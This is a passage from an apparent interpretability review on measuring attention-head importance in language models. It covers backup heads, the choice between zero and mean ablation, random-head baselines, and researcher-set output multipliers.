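Some heads duplicate each other, so removing one may change nothing even though removing both ruins the answer. Kadem and Zheng point out that such a head has no fixed importance, because the effect of removing it depends on which others remain. Removing heads in groups, as most of these experiments do, makes these backups easier to detect. Fitting all the gates together also takes backups into account, but its results differ from run to run. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other heads may have compensated for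 some of those they removed.

### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Suppose a head always writes between 9 and 11 units of some feature, and later layers depend on receiving about 10. Setting the output to zero removes that constant, so the model may fail even if the variation between 9 and 11 carries no useful information. Replacing the output with its average of 10 removes only the variation. Ma and colleagues and Pinier and colleagues set outputs to zero or close to it, whereas Gema and colleagues used average queries to keep later activations closer to normal.

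Averages don't solve the problem completely, because 50 heads that each behave as they would on an average prompt may form a combination that never occurs in practice. Large multipliers are riskier still. A factor of 5 would turn the 10 units in this example into 50, and a factor of −1 would turn them into −10. Comparisons with random heads help because they show how much damage the same kind of disturbance does elsewhere. They are most convincing when the random heads come from the same layers as the heads being tested, as in *Head Pursuit*. Pinier and colleagues did not match layers but recommend doing so in future.

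### Multipliers that researchers supply

If scaling up a head's output improves an answer, the head was carrying something useful and the model had been giving it too little weight. But the improvement doesn't show that the model ever adjusts that weight itself to suit the task.

In these experiments, researchers chose the heads and set or trained the multipliers, then kept them fixed while the model ran. Multiplying a whole head doesn't change which tokens that head favours, unlike steering the "correct answer" features.

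To show that a model applies gain to its own heads, researchers would have to change only the task. The measurements in Falcon-H1-1.5B come closest to this test, but a single multiplier on the head's output could not explain them.
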